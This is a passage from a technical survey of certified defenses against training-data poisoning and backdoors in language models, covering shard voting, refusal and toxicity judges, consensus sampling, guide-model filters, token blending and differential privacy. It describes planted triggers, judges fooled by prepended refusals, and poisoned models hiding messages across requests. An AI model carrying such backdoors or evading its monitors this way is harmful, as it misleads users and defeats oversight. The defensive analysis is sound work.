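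Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i from m to n.

If all n answers are refusals, this simplifies to p = α^(1/n). To keep the total chance of error at 5% over 25 models, the developer can set α to 0.05/25 = 0.002. Nine refusals out of nine, or 12 out of 13, are enough to show that a model refuses more than half the time. If 20 of the 25 models meet this standard, the ensemble has a certified radius of 7 for a vote in which each model is labeled by what it does more than half the time. Estimating these labels from sampled answers adds a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong, however few examples the attacker changed.

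A model that refuses 51% of the time counts as much in this vote as one that always refuses. To limit how often the system complies, the developer needs a higher lower bound on each model's probability of refusing. Showing that a model refuses at least 90% of the time takes 59 refusals in 59 sampled answers. If all 25 models meet that standard and the system votes on one fresh answer from each, it refuses at least 99.4% of the time even when the attacker controls seven models. A system that followed one randomly chosen model would refuse only 65% of the time.

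*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling error by searching through a model's possible answers, most probable first. The total probability of the finished answers that pass the test is a lower limit on the model's chance of passing, and 1 minus the total probability of those that fail is an upper limit. Both limits hold no matter when the search stops. On toxicity prompts, with answers of at most 32 tokens, the search took about two minutes per prompt, and the limits for Qwen3-4B still averaged 0.68 and 0.91. The method also needs the model's token probabilities and covers only sampling at temperature 1.

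### Who writes the released answer?

As with other labels, the vote protects the decision to refuse or comply but not the wording of the response. A refusal can be a fixed sentence, but if the ensemble votes to comply, a model still has to generate the answer.

If one designated shard model writes the answer, a single poisoned example in that shard may be enough to control the text. If the system picks one of the 25 models at random, an attacker who controls seven of them writes the answer 28% of the time. Choosing only among models on the winning side can raise that share. For example, if 20 models vote to comply and all seven poisoned models are among them, it rises to 35%. A model trained on the whole dataset would probably write better, but it would be trained on every poisoned example. Token voting limits the attacker to k votes at each step, but it certifies only short texts, as described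 earlier.

The same gap affects toxicity. If 25 models each write an answer and the vote is 20 to 5 for "not toxic", the user may still be reading one of the five answers judged toxic, or a text that none of the 25 models wrote.

### Filter or vote?

A more direct method for toxicity is to run the test on the text the system is about to release. The comparison below is an inference from how the two methods work, not a published result.

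Suppose the system filters its output, releasing a text only if it passes the toxicity test and otherwise printing a fixed apology. Every released answer then passes the test, whatever the attacker did to the training data and whatever trigger the prompt contains. This guarantee needs no shards and no limit on how much data the attacker poisons. It works if the filter is sound, meaning that no toxic text passes it. For a property that depends on the text alone, a vote adds little to a sound filter.

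If a trigger makes the model write toxic text, a filter that blocks the text still leaves the user with only an apology, whereas an ensemble with a sufficient margin might have given a normal answer. Letting the model try again is risky when the filter is imperfect. If the filter misses 10% of toxic texts and a triggered model writes nothing else, a system that allows ten attempts releases a toxic text 65% of the time. Emde and colleagues prove a limit for their off-topic filter that also grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

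*C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper limit on the risk of a system's filtered output that holds with a chosen confidence. It can also find system settings whose risk stays below a target. The limit is estimated from sampled prompts, so the risk may be quite different for a prompt chosen by an attacker.

Refusal is harder to filter because the right decision depends on the prompt. A filter that let only refusals through would make the system useless, and one that blocked refusals would release dangerous instructions. The developer could use a judge that looks at the prompt and answer together, but that judge would have to make the same decision that refusal training was supposed to teach the model. If the developer has no judge good enough, the best available reference is the decision a cleanly trained ensemble would have made, and the vote protects that decision. This protection also covers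 the opposite attack, in which a trigger makes the system refuse harmless questions, such as which cleaning products are safe to store together.

So voting adds most where the developer can recognize the behavior but cannot write down when it is appropriate.

### How good are the tests?

The simplest refusal test searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) each checked phrase matching and a trained classifier against human labels. The three papers used different responses, so the rows of the table are not comparable.

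| Source | Accuracy of phrase matching | Accuracy of a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 68% | 86% |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% | 96.3% |

Phrase matching mostly fails by missing refusals with unusual wording. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, it found only 56% of refusals. At that rate it would recognize about 11 of the 20 refusals in the example, and the ensemble would comply by 14 votes to 11, with a certified radius of 1. The certificate would be valid because the clean ensemble would also have complied under the same test. The trained classifier found 93% of refusals. Its overall accuracy was close to the 90.5% rate at which the two human annotators agreed, so part of the remaining error may come from cases where people disagree about what a refusal is.

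Tests for harmful content have larger gaps. The automated judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which combines three evaluators, agreed with people on 89% of 600 examples. But it missed a third of the harmful answers about biology and 11% of those about hacking. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 labeled responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful ones, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. The other three judges, all small general-purpose language models, found 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful responses. Gao did not tune their prompts, so better ones might narrow the difference.

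*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic result. It compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that changes in the attack, the model under attack and the topic can bring the judges' accuracy close to chance. But the labels cover only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to difficult cases, which an attacker would aim for.

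### Answers that refuse and comply

Many difficult cases are answers that begin with a disclaimer and then provide what the user asked for. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts them in a separate category, "partial refusal". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts them as compliance, because the model still produced the harmful material. The human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-level scale and counted partial compliance as harmful, even when the instructions would not have worked.

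The choice of test can change the certificate more than any improvement in the voting method. Suppose that 14 of the 20 refusals in the example are complete and the other six are disclaimers followed by instructions. If the test counts disclaimers as refusals, the vote is 20 to 5 and the certified radius is 7. If it counts them as compliance, the vote is 14 to 11 and the radius is 1. Phrase matching tends to give the larger radius because it counts any text containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

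### Misled judges and poisoned judges

An attacker can also write text that misleads the judge. Gao found that putting a refusal sentence in front of an unchanged harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the language-model judges' correct verdicts, though two of the three rates were measured on fewer than 50 answers. This almost never changed the trained classifier's verdicts. However, when Gao used the classifier's weights to search for misleading additions, 21 of 30 verdicts changed.

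This kind of deception is more dangerous for a filter than for a vote. If a poisoned model's answer fools a filter, the harmful text goes straight to the user. Fooling the judge in a vote gains the attacker only one vote, which the proof already counts as the attacker's. The other shard models are not expected to write misleading answers unless the prompt itself induces them to, and in that case the clean ensemble would have written them too.

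Like the encoder that compares meanings, the judge can be poisoned through its own training data, which the shards' budget does not cover. If the judge had the James Bond backdoor, every toxic answer that mentioned James Bond could pass, even if no shard contained any poison. This is a common-mode failure, in which a fault in one shared component makes all members of the ensemble fail in the same way. The measurements above cover only ordinary errors and misleading text, so they give no error rate for a judge with a planted trigger.

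The developer can train the judge only on data that the attacker cannot alter, or divide the judge's training data as well. If a hash function assigns the judge's examples to the same 25 shards, and each shard's judge labels only the answer of that shard's model, a poisoned example in either the model's or the judge's training data still changes at most one vote. More simply, each shard's model can label its own answer. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, language models classified their own responses after a keyword search had removed the obvious refusals. Self-labeling would be a poor check on a single poisoned model, but in an ensemble, a model that mislabels its own answer still has only one vote. Separate shard judges and self-labeling both reduce accuracy, because each judge learns from a small part of the data.

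### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Other work certifies how often a trained model shows a behavior across many prompts, without dividing its training data. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMCert-B, earlier known as QuaCer-B, which checks whether a model treats demographic groups differently.

1. Start with prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a request to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession.
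2. Draw a random prefix from a chosen distribution, such as random tokens or modified jailbreaks (texts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and put it in front of each prompt.
3. Collect the model's answers and run a bias detector on them.
4. Repeat this 50 times and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

A certificate takes one or two minutes and works for models available only through an online service. It can reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. On one dataset, Mistral-7B gave unbiased answers 100% of the time without a prefix, but with modified jailbreaks, the lower and upper limits on that rate averaged 22% and 42%. GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time without a prefix, and its limits with the jailbreaks averaged 80% and 96%. The bias detector agreed with people in 76% of cases, and some models scored well simply because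 they refused to answer.

Later work broadens the method. *Lumos* (2025) provides a language for describing what to certify, and one of its examples generates questions about which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* builds its prompts from a graph of facts and adds distracting text. Wadhwa and colleagues combine random prompts with their search for rare answers, and call a prompt risky if the answer fails the test more than 10% of the time. When they tested whether models reveal private email addresses, at least 42% of the prompt distribution was risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. Their search certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling answers did, because each repeated sample uses computation without adding information.

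These certificates can miss a rare trigger. If 50 sampled prompts all pass, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 0.93 to 1, so the failure rate could still be as high as 7%. A trigger that appears in one prompt in a thousand would be missing from all 50 samples 95% of the time. A developer would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A deliberately chosen trigger can be far rarer. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that their random prefixes include every possible jailbreak of the chosen length, even undiscovered ones. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular five-token trigger would come up about once in 3 × 10²³ draws. A model that always misbehaved on that trigger could still have a correct certificate with a lower limit very close to 1. The person who planted the trigger doesn't draw prompts at random, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe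 their certificates as covering average behavior, not the worst case. Wadhwa and colleagues' search has the same limitation, since it covers rare answers only to the prompts they drew.

### What refusal and toxicity tests cannot see

Even when the prompt contains the trigger, a perfect judge detects only the behavior the developer named. The table lists some behaviors an attacker might attach to a trigger and shows whether each test's verdict would normally change.

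| Planted behavior | Refusal test | Toxicity test |
|---|---|---|
| Politely answers dangerous requests | Changes | No change |
| Refuses harmless requests | Changes | No change |
| Insults the user while answering | No change | Changes |
| Mentions a chosen company or politician | No change | No change |
| Writes code with a security flaw | No change | No change |
| Changes 2.3 g to 2.2 g in a chemical protocol | No change | No change |

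Ghitu and Wicker ran the attack in the fourth row, with Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration as the subjects. An answer that praises Tesla is neither a refusal nor toxic, so both votes would still be unanimous even if all 25 models had this backdoor.

Doing well on one test is also weak evidence about another. In Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, 54 out of 300, but 103 of its 300 coding prompts were risky. The result also depends on which text the developer tests. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and on coding tasks the draft in the reasoning often passed the security test even though the final answer did not reliably pass. For one model, 22% of the passing drafts were followed by a risky answer, and for another, 49% were.

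A developer can add more predicates, such as "mentions a car company" or "passes a code scanner". If every vote has a radius of at least k, all the decisions hold at the same time, just as they do for the tokens of a text. But the winning verdicts may not describe any one answer. Suppose 17 of the 25 models pass each of three tests, and no model fails more than one. Every vote then has a margin of 9 and a certified radius of 4, but only one model gives an answer that passes all three tests. One poisoned example in that model's shard could remove the answer.

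## Can agreement between models bound what is generated?

A vote on a behavior protects only the behavior the developer named. Another kind of guarantee comes from comparing the probabilities that several models give to the same text, and releasing the text only if enough of them could plausibly have written it. This needs neither a test nor matching answers. A language model can compute the probability of a text, even one that another model wrote, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the text's tokens.

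### The copyright result

The idea comes from copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted to train models on protected works without the models reproducing them. They compare the trained model with one that never saw the work, which could write the same text by accident but is very unlikely to if the text is long. They call the trained model near access-free if, for a given prompt, it is at most 2ᵇ times as likely to produce any given text as the model that never saw the work, where b is measured in bits. The same limit holds for any set of texts, because the probabilities of the individual texts add up.

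Their algorithm, CP-Δ, has four steps.

1. Split the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one part.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Score every possible text by the lower of the two probabilities the models give it.
4. Divide the scores by their sum, Z, so that they become probabilities, and sample from them.

The sum Z is the overlap of the two models, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance. For any protected work, one of the two models was trained without it, and each text's score is at most its probability under that model. After dividing by Z, a text is therefore at most 1/Z times as likely as under that model.

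Suppose two models each recite a different memorized work half the time and otherwise write ordinary text with the same probabilities. Neither model can recite the other's work, so both works score zero. The overlap is 0.5, and the combined model writes only ordinary text.

Computing Z requires summing scores over every possible text, and *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) notes that this may be infeasible for language models. Vyas and colleagues also give a version that avoids the sum. It draws an output from any model, even one trained on all the data, and keeps it only if its probability under that model is at most 2ᶜ times its probability under each of the two reference models.

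They tried this on an image generator whose training set contained many copies of two extra pictures. With c = 500, the system rejected 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of 2,000 released images was a copy. A multiplier of 2⁵⁰⁰ is still meaningful because they estimate that a model without access to a given image would reproduce it with probability about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰.

### From a protected work to a poisoned example

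If a work appears in at most m training examples, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts, so at least one part does not contain it. Similarly, if a hash function assigns each example to one of k + 1 shards, k poisoned examples reach at most k shards, and at least one shard's model is clean. The lowest probability that the k + 1 models assign to an output is never above the clean model's, so we don't need to know which model is clean. A majority vote would need at least 2k + 1 shards for the clean models to outnumber the poisoned ones.

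But a model is much more likely to produce a harmful answer by chance than an exact copy, because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. A clean model might recommend mixing bleach with ammonia once in a million requests. One in a million is about 2⁻²⁰, so a multiplier of 2²⁰ or more leaves no guarantee.

An attacker can also manipulate Z, a possibility that Vyas and colleagues had no reason to consider. Suppose the clean model recommends the mixture in one particular sentence with a probability of one in a million, and a poisoned model writes that sentence every time. The sentence scores one in a million, and every other text scores zero because the poisoned model would never write it. The system must always answer, so it divides each score by their sum, Z, which gives the harmful sentence a probability of 1. The theorem still holds, but its limit on that probability is also 1.

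### Consensus sampling

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) remove this danger by letting the system abstain. The developer has S models, assumes that at least h of them are safe, and chooses a maximum number of rounds, R.

1. Pick one of the S models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the S models gives to that answer.
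3. Release the answer with a probability equal to the average of the h lowest values divided by the average of all S values.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

The proof starts with one round and one possible answer. The chance that the round proposes this answer is the average of the probabilities that the S models assign to it. Multiplying this by the chance of release gives the average of the h lowest probabilities. No group of h models has a lower average, so the result is at most the average for the h safest models. Summing over the harmful set U shows that the chance of a round releasing a harmful answer is at most the average risk of those h models. Over R rounds, the risk is at most R times that average.

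This holds for every prompt, with or without a trigger, and for every harmful set. The developer never has to write down U or recognize a harmful answer.

Suppose there are 21 shard models and the attacker can poison at most five examples. At least 16 models are clean, so h = 16. If each clean model has a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, and R = 100, the system's chance is at most one in ten thousand. If the system instead released the answer of one model picked at random, that answer could be harmful 24% of the time.

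In the worst case, all five poisoned models always write the same harmful sentence. That sentence is then proposed in 24% of rounds. The 16 lowest probabilities for it average one in a million, so once proposed, it has only about a four-in-a-million chance of release. The result is one harmful release per million rounds.

The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption about the clean models. The developer can't measure these models' risk on the triggered prompt in advance, because the developer doesn't know which models are clean or what the trigger is. If all 21 models shared a poisoned pretrained model, the assumption that 16 are clean would also be false.

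### The worst of a hundred answers

Kalai and colleagues prove that the outputs are the same as those of a procedure that draws R answers from the clean models, then uses a rule that depends on the poisoned models to select one of them or abstain. With R = 100, the attacker can at most choose the worst of 100 clean answers.

The guarantee is therefore strong only for harms that clean models rarely produce. Ghitu and Wicker tested a backdoor that made a model mention Tesla. If clean models mention Tesla in 1% of their answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred answers does, so the backdoor could raise the rate from 1% to 63% without violating the guarantee. If clean models write 2.2 g instead of 2.3 g once in a thousand times, an attacker could raise that rate to almost 10%.

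The limit also applies to each request separately. If the limit is one in 10,000, a user who knows the trigger and submits it 10,000 times could expect one harmful answer. A poisoned model could also spread a hidden message over several requests. Choosing one of 100 answers or abstaining conveys at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, so the model could leak a 67-bit secret over about ten requests.

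*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a similar objection to near access-freeness, which gives no guarantee across multiple prompts. It also proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying, and that a single prompt built from a work's unprotected ideas can fall outside the guarantee.

Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than S − h models to defeat it. Many jailbreaks work on models from different developers, so a single prompt could jailbreak the clean models as well.

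### How often does the system answer?

Consensus sampling abstains when the models rarely write the same things. With two models and h = 1, the chance that a round releases an answer equals their overlap. If each token multiplied the overlap by 0.95, for example, the overlap after 200 tokens would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. With R = 100 rounds, the system would answer about 0.35% of the time.

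More rounds would increase the share of requests answered, but each round raises the risk limit. Answering half of all requests would take about 20,000 rounds, which would raise the limit to 2% if the clean risk is one in a million.

The only measurements for ordinary language models suggest that 0.95 is too high an estimate of the overlap per token. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web text, and compared their probabilities for single tokens. The average bound was 0.228 bits for models with 350 million parameters and 0.508 bits for models with 125 million, which correspond to overlaps of about 0.85 and 0.70 per token. Larger models might agree more, but an overlap of 0.85 per token shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ over 200 tokens.

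Multiplying the per-token overlaps may exaggerate the problem, though. It is exact if each model puts a fixed share of its probability on tokens the other never writes. If both models write the same tokens with slightly different frequencies, the differences partly cancel over a long text. For example, suppose two sources each write 64 independent bits, and each bit is a 1 with probability 50% in the first source and 52% in the second. Their overlap is 98% for a single bit. Multiplying gives 27% for all 64 bits, but the true overlap is about 87%.

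Kalai and colleagues add that a good model tends to continue in the style a text already has, so a difference in punctuation habits need not reduce the overlap between models with every sentence. They still describe low overlap as a crucial limitation and say that overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer.

An attacker can also cause abstention deliberately. If h = 1, one poisoned model can give zero probability to everything the clean models would write, and the system never answers. The same is possible whenever at least h models are poisoned. If the clean models are a majority, Kalai and colleagues prove that the system abstains with a probability of at most

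(1 − Δ/h)ᴿ,

where Δ is the largest overlap shared by any S − h + 1 of the clean models. In the example with 21 models, that means six clean models. If six of them share an overlap of 0.5, the system abstains at most 4% of the time, whatever the poisoned models do. If the best six share only 0.000035, the theorem guarantees an answer just 0.02% of the time.

Short, tightly specified answers avoid most of this difficulty. Kalai and colleagues give yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and the identification of a fact as examples. For longer texts, they suggest that several large models could each write a short hint and pass it to one small, trusted model, which would write the answer. The final texts would follow similar distributions.

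They also propose making acceptance up to 2ᴸ times as likely, which raises the risk limit by the same factor. Fully compensating for an overlap of 0.000035 would require an L of almost 15, which would multiply the risk limit by more than 28,000. They argue for accepting such a limit because an attacker who can't see the clean models may be unable to exploit it.

### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on hidden messages, because inspecting an output may not reveal one. Their first experiment used the two 64-bit sources described above and a third source that set between 1 and 16 of the bits to a secret. They ran 20,000 trials for each setting, with one to five rounds and h = 2.

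Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more than short ones. It could do little to suppress a one-bit secret, since half of all random strings contain it. The acceptance rule implies that with a 16-bit secret, the system should abstain about 56% of the time after one round and 6% after five.

The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images from tokens. Two sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in normal-looking images. The table shows the results for 30 prompts.

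| Method | No image released | Released image hides the number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%. The setup also avoided the overlap problem, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The third source gave zero probability to every image except its own, which made its images easy to reject. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. They did not test separately trained language models on long answers, where abstention should be most common.

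### Forcing an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it shortlists up to h answers that came closest to acceptance. For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the S − h highest probabilities that the models gave that answer, then releases the answer with the largest total.

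This adds a second term to the risk limit. The risk is at most R times the average clean risk, plus (1 − Z)ᴿρ, where Z is the chance that one round releases an answer and ρ is the chance that the final choice is harmful. The paper calls the second term negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. But for the two models with an overlap of 0.000035 and R = 100, (1 − Z)ᴿ is 0.9965. The proof allows ρ to be 1, so the limit is above 99%.

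The rule for the final choice can also favor the attacker. Take the 21 models again, with five poisoned and h = 16, but only ten rounds. After ten rejections, ordinary consensus sampling would abstain, but here all ten rejected answers fit on the shortlist. If the five poisoned models each give the same harmful sentence a probability of 1, its total is 5, the highest possible, and it beats any long answer from a clean model. The sentence only has to be among the ten proposals, which happens 93% of the time.

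The paper's experiments don't include this attack. They simulate safe models using the output probabilities of three Qwen models on harmful prompts, and unsafe models by perturbing those probabilities. The table shows results for groups with a safe majority. The middle row follows by subtraction.

| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
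| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% |

The paper highlights the rise in answers from safe models, but users also receive more than twice as many answers from unsafe models, though these are a smaller share of the answers released (17% instead of 28%). When the unsafe models coordinated, the share of all requests they answered rose from 15.6% to 32.1%. These figures show which model wrote each answer, not whether the text was harmful, so they don't show whether the risk limit holds.

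For a harmless question, a wrong refusal may be worse than a small risk, so a system that always answers could be the better choice. But when a request about toxic gas contains the attacker's trigger, a system that can abstain lets the attacker block the answer without controlling it.

### A small clean model as the reference

A developer with one trusted source of data does not need to know how many models are clean. VALID, a chatbot filter by Emde and colleagues, already has the right structure for this because its guide, a small second model, never sees the prompt.

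Let y be an answer of N tokens, G(y) its probability under the guide, and T the number of tries before the system abstains. VALID accepts y only if the large model's probability for it is at most 2^(cN) × G(y), where c is a threshold per token. Each try therefore releases y with at most that probability, and for every prompt,

probability of releasing y ≤ 2^(cN) × T × G(y).

Emde and colleagues use this theorem against manipulative prompts, but the proof does not depend on how the large model was trained. The limit therefore also holds if the large model is poisoned, no matter how many training examples the attacker changed or what trigger the prompt contains. The guarantee allows no poisoning of the guide's training data.

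That inference requires a guide that is independent of the large model, and the guide in their medical experiment was not fully independent. They trained a 184-million-parameter guide on PubMedQA, a set of about 200,000 medical questions and answers, and then fine-tuned it on answers written by the large model, Llama-3-8B. If the large model had been poisoned, the fine-tuning could have poisoned the guide too.

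With the threshold set to reject 10% of on-topic texts, the limit on an individual text was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of off-topic texts in each of three domains. For the medical system, Emde and colleagues also measured how much the guarantee reduced accuracy, counting a question as correct only if the large model answered it correctly and the filter would let the correct answer through.

| Limit on each off-topic text in the test set | PubMedQA score |
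|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

As with off-topic answers, these limits add up over a set of texts. If a piece of harmful advice has 34 places where either of two words would fit, it has about 17 billion versions, so even a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ on each version adds up to more than 1.

For harmful answers of N tokens, the sum of the limits is 2^(cN) × T × G(U), where G(U) is the guide's total probability of writing any of them. In the medical test, the threshold c that best separated on-topic from off-topic texts was 5.35, which makes 2^(cN) equal to 2⁵³⁵ for a 100-token answer. A single long text can still have a tiny limit, because its probability under the guide may be smaller than 2⁻⁵³⁵. But if the guide writes some harmful 100-token answer even once in a billion attempts, the limit on the whole set is far above 1 and therefore guarantees nothing.

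Consensus sampling has a multiplier of R regardless of length, but its chance of answering falls as answers get longer. VALID can keep answering long requests because its multiplier grows with every token. With both methods, small disagreements between models accumulate over a long text and increase either abstentions or risk.

Emde and colleagues also expect that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A guide trained on good cleaning advice might assign "mix bleach with ammonia" almost as high a probability as "never mix bleach with ammonia". Because the guide isn't given the question, it could accept "once a year" as an answer both to a question about tax reports and to one about how often to shower. VALID could make it very unlikely that a poisoned medical chatbot outputs a particular car advertisement, but it offers little protection against wrong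 medical advice.

### Blending models at every token

Some systems blend the models' probabilities for each token, which takes less computation than comparing whole answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this against poisoned data in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*. They fine-tuned Llama2 13B on 300 questions and phrases paired with subtly insulting answers. For each token, they then took a weighted average of this model's scores and those of the ordinary Llama2 7B, which they assumed to be clean. With equal weights, this is a version of CP-Δ that bounds the average divergence instead of the worst case.

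The table shows results at a temperature of 0.2. The first row counts outputs that match at least eight consecutive tokens of the planted answers. LAMBADA tests word prediction and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

| Weight of the poisoned model | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with planted answers | 5.095 | 3.427 | 0.682 | 0.001 | 0 |
| LAMBADA | 76.3% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 74.9% |
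| LogiQA | 40.3% | 36.3% | 35.2% | 30.7% | 27.0% |

At a weight of 0.2, the planted answers almost disappear, but so does most of the larger model's advantage in reasoning. The count also misses insults that use other words.

A determined attacker could do better, because the blend always picks some token. Suppose the clean model assigns a harmful token a probability 10,000 times lower than a harmless one, while the poisoned model assigns it a probability 10²⁰ times higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the clean model lowers the harmful token's relative probability by a factor of 10^3.2 and the poisoned model raises it by a factor of 10⁴, so the blend makes the harmful token about six times as likely as the harmless one.

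In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) combine two models with CP-Fuse, which adjusts each model's share of the mix as the text grows. It gives less weight to whichever model assigned the higher probability to the text so far, so that neither model can reproduce a long memorized passage. They trained pairs of models on separate sets of 3,000 examples until the models had memorized them, then measured the longest copied passages. The average length of these passages fell from about 1,470 characters to 70 on Python code, compared with 273 for CP-Δ applied to each token. On stories it fell from 1,316 to 28, and the fluency score stayed the same.

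The rule that prevents copying could help an attacker. If a poisoned model gives ordinary openings a very low probability, CP-Fuse gives that model more weight, and in the extreme case the poisoned model alone determines the next token. Abad and colleagues designed the method for models that memorize by accident and did not test it on poisoned models.

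## How far does differential privacy limit what poisoned data can do to generated text?

Differential privacy can protect one model on its own, whereas votes, filters and blends all compare several. It makes training random enough that no single example changes the result much. It was developed to keep personal records private, but Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that it also limits poisoning.

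Let D and D′ be training sets that differ in one example, and let E be any set of models that training could produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and E,

P(training on D′ gives a model in E) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D gives a model in E) + δ.

The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and 2,981 for ε = 8. The allowance δ is normally tiny. If E contains the models that recommend mixing bleach with ammonia whenever a prompt mentions James Bond, the inequality limits the chance that training produces a model with that backdoor.

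### Clipping and noise

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to fit a batch of examples better, and repeats this with other batches many thousands of times. An example's gradient is the adjustment that would fit that example better. DP-SGD, the differentially private version, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

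1. Draw a random batch, in which each example appears with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute every example's gradient separately, and clip it. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the model in one update, and the added noise makes that change hard to detect. Accounting software combines the effects of all the updates into values for ε and δ.

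Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports 100,000 updates, each on about 518,000 sequences of text. The noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of about 0.61C, which is less than the largest contribution a single sequence could make to an update. But if the batches were drawn evenly from all 13 trillion tokens of training data, each sequence was used in only about four updates, and an attacker could not have known which ones.

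### From one poisoned example to k

Suppose clean training gives a model in E with probability p. One poisoned example can raise this to at most e^ε p + δ. A second one multiplies the result by e^ε again and adds another δ, which gives e^(2ε) p + δ(1 + e^ε). After k poisoned examples, the limit is

e^(kε) p + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = e^(kε) p + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This extension to several examples is called group privacy. Ma and colleagues prove the equivalent result for an attacker who wants to lower an average cost. The last lines of their proof have a sign error in the exponent, but the theorem is correct.

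If δ is negligible, an attacker needs at least ln(τ)/ε poisoned examples to make an event τ times as likely. Raising the probability of an event from one in a million to 1% means making it 10,000 times as likely. Since ln(10,000) is about 9.2, the event stays below 1% with k poisoned examples as long as kε is below 9.2. The table shows the largest k that satisfies the same condition for events of different rarity.

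| ε | Clean probability of one in a thousand | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0368 | 62 | 250 | 437 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 92 | 161 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The guarantee tolerates slightly more poisoned examples when an event is rarer. At ε = 2, it tolerates three or four more for an event that is a thousand times rarer.

The table ignores δ, which is not always safe. For k = 250 and ε = 0.0368, the formula multiplies δ by about 270,000. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) used a δ of 10⁻⁵ for DP-SGD, and with that value the δ term alone would exceed 1. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out that the full privacy profile can give tighter limits than a single pair of ε and δ. The table's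 budgets are therefore what a published pair guarantees, and the true budgets may be larger.

### Every trigger and every wording

The guarantee covers generated text because of a property called post-processing. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that no data-independent computation on the output of a private procedure can weaken the guarantee. Generating a reply is such a computation, since it uses the model, the prompt and perhaps some random numbers, but does not use the training set directly.

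The developer therefore does not need a vote, a judge or a list of harmful phrases. The same ε limits the chance that the model insults a user, changes 2.3 g to 2.2 g in a chemical protocol, or praises Tesla in French when the prompt contains a certain date. The guarantee also covers whole conversations, which token voting could not, and it still holds after later fine-tuning, provided the attacker has not tampered with the fine-tuning data.

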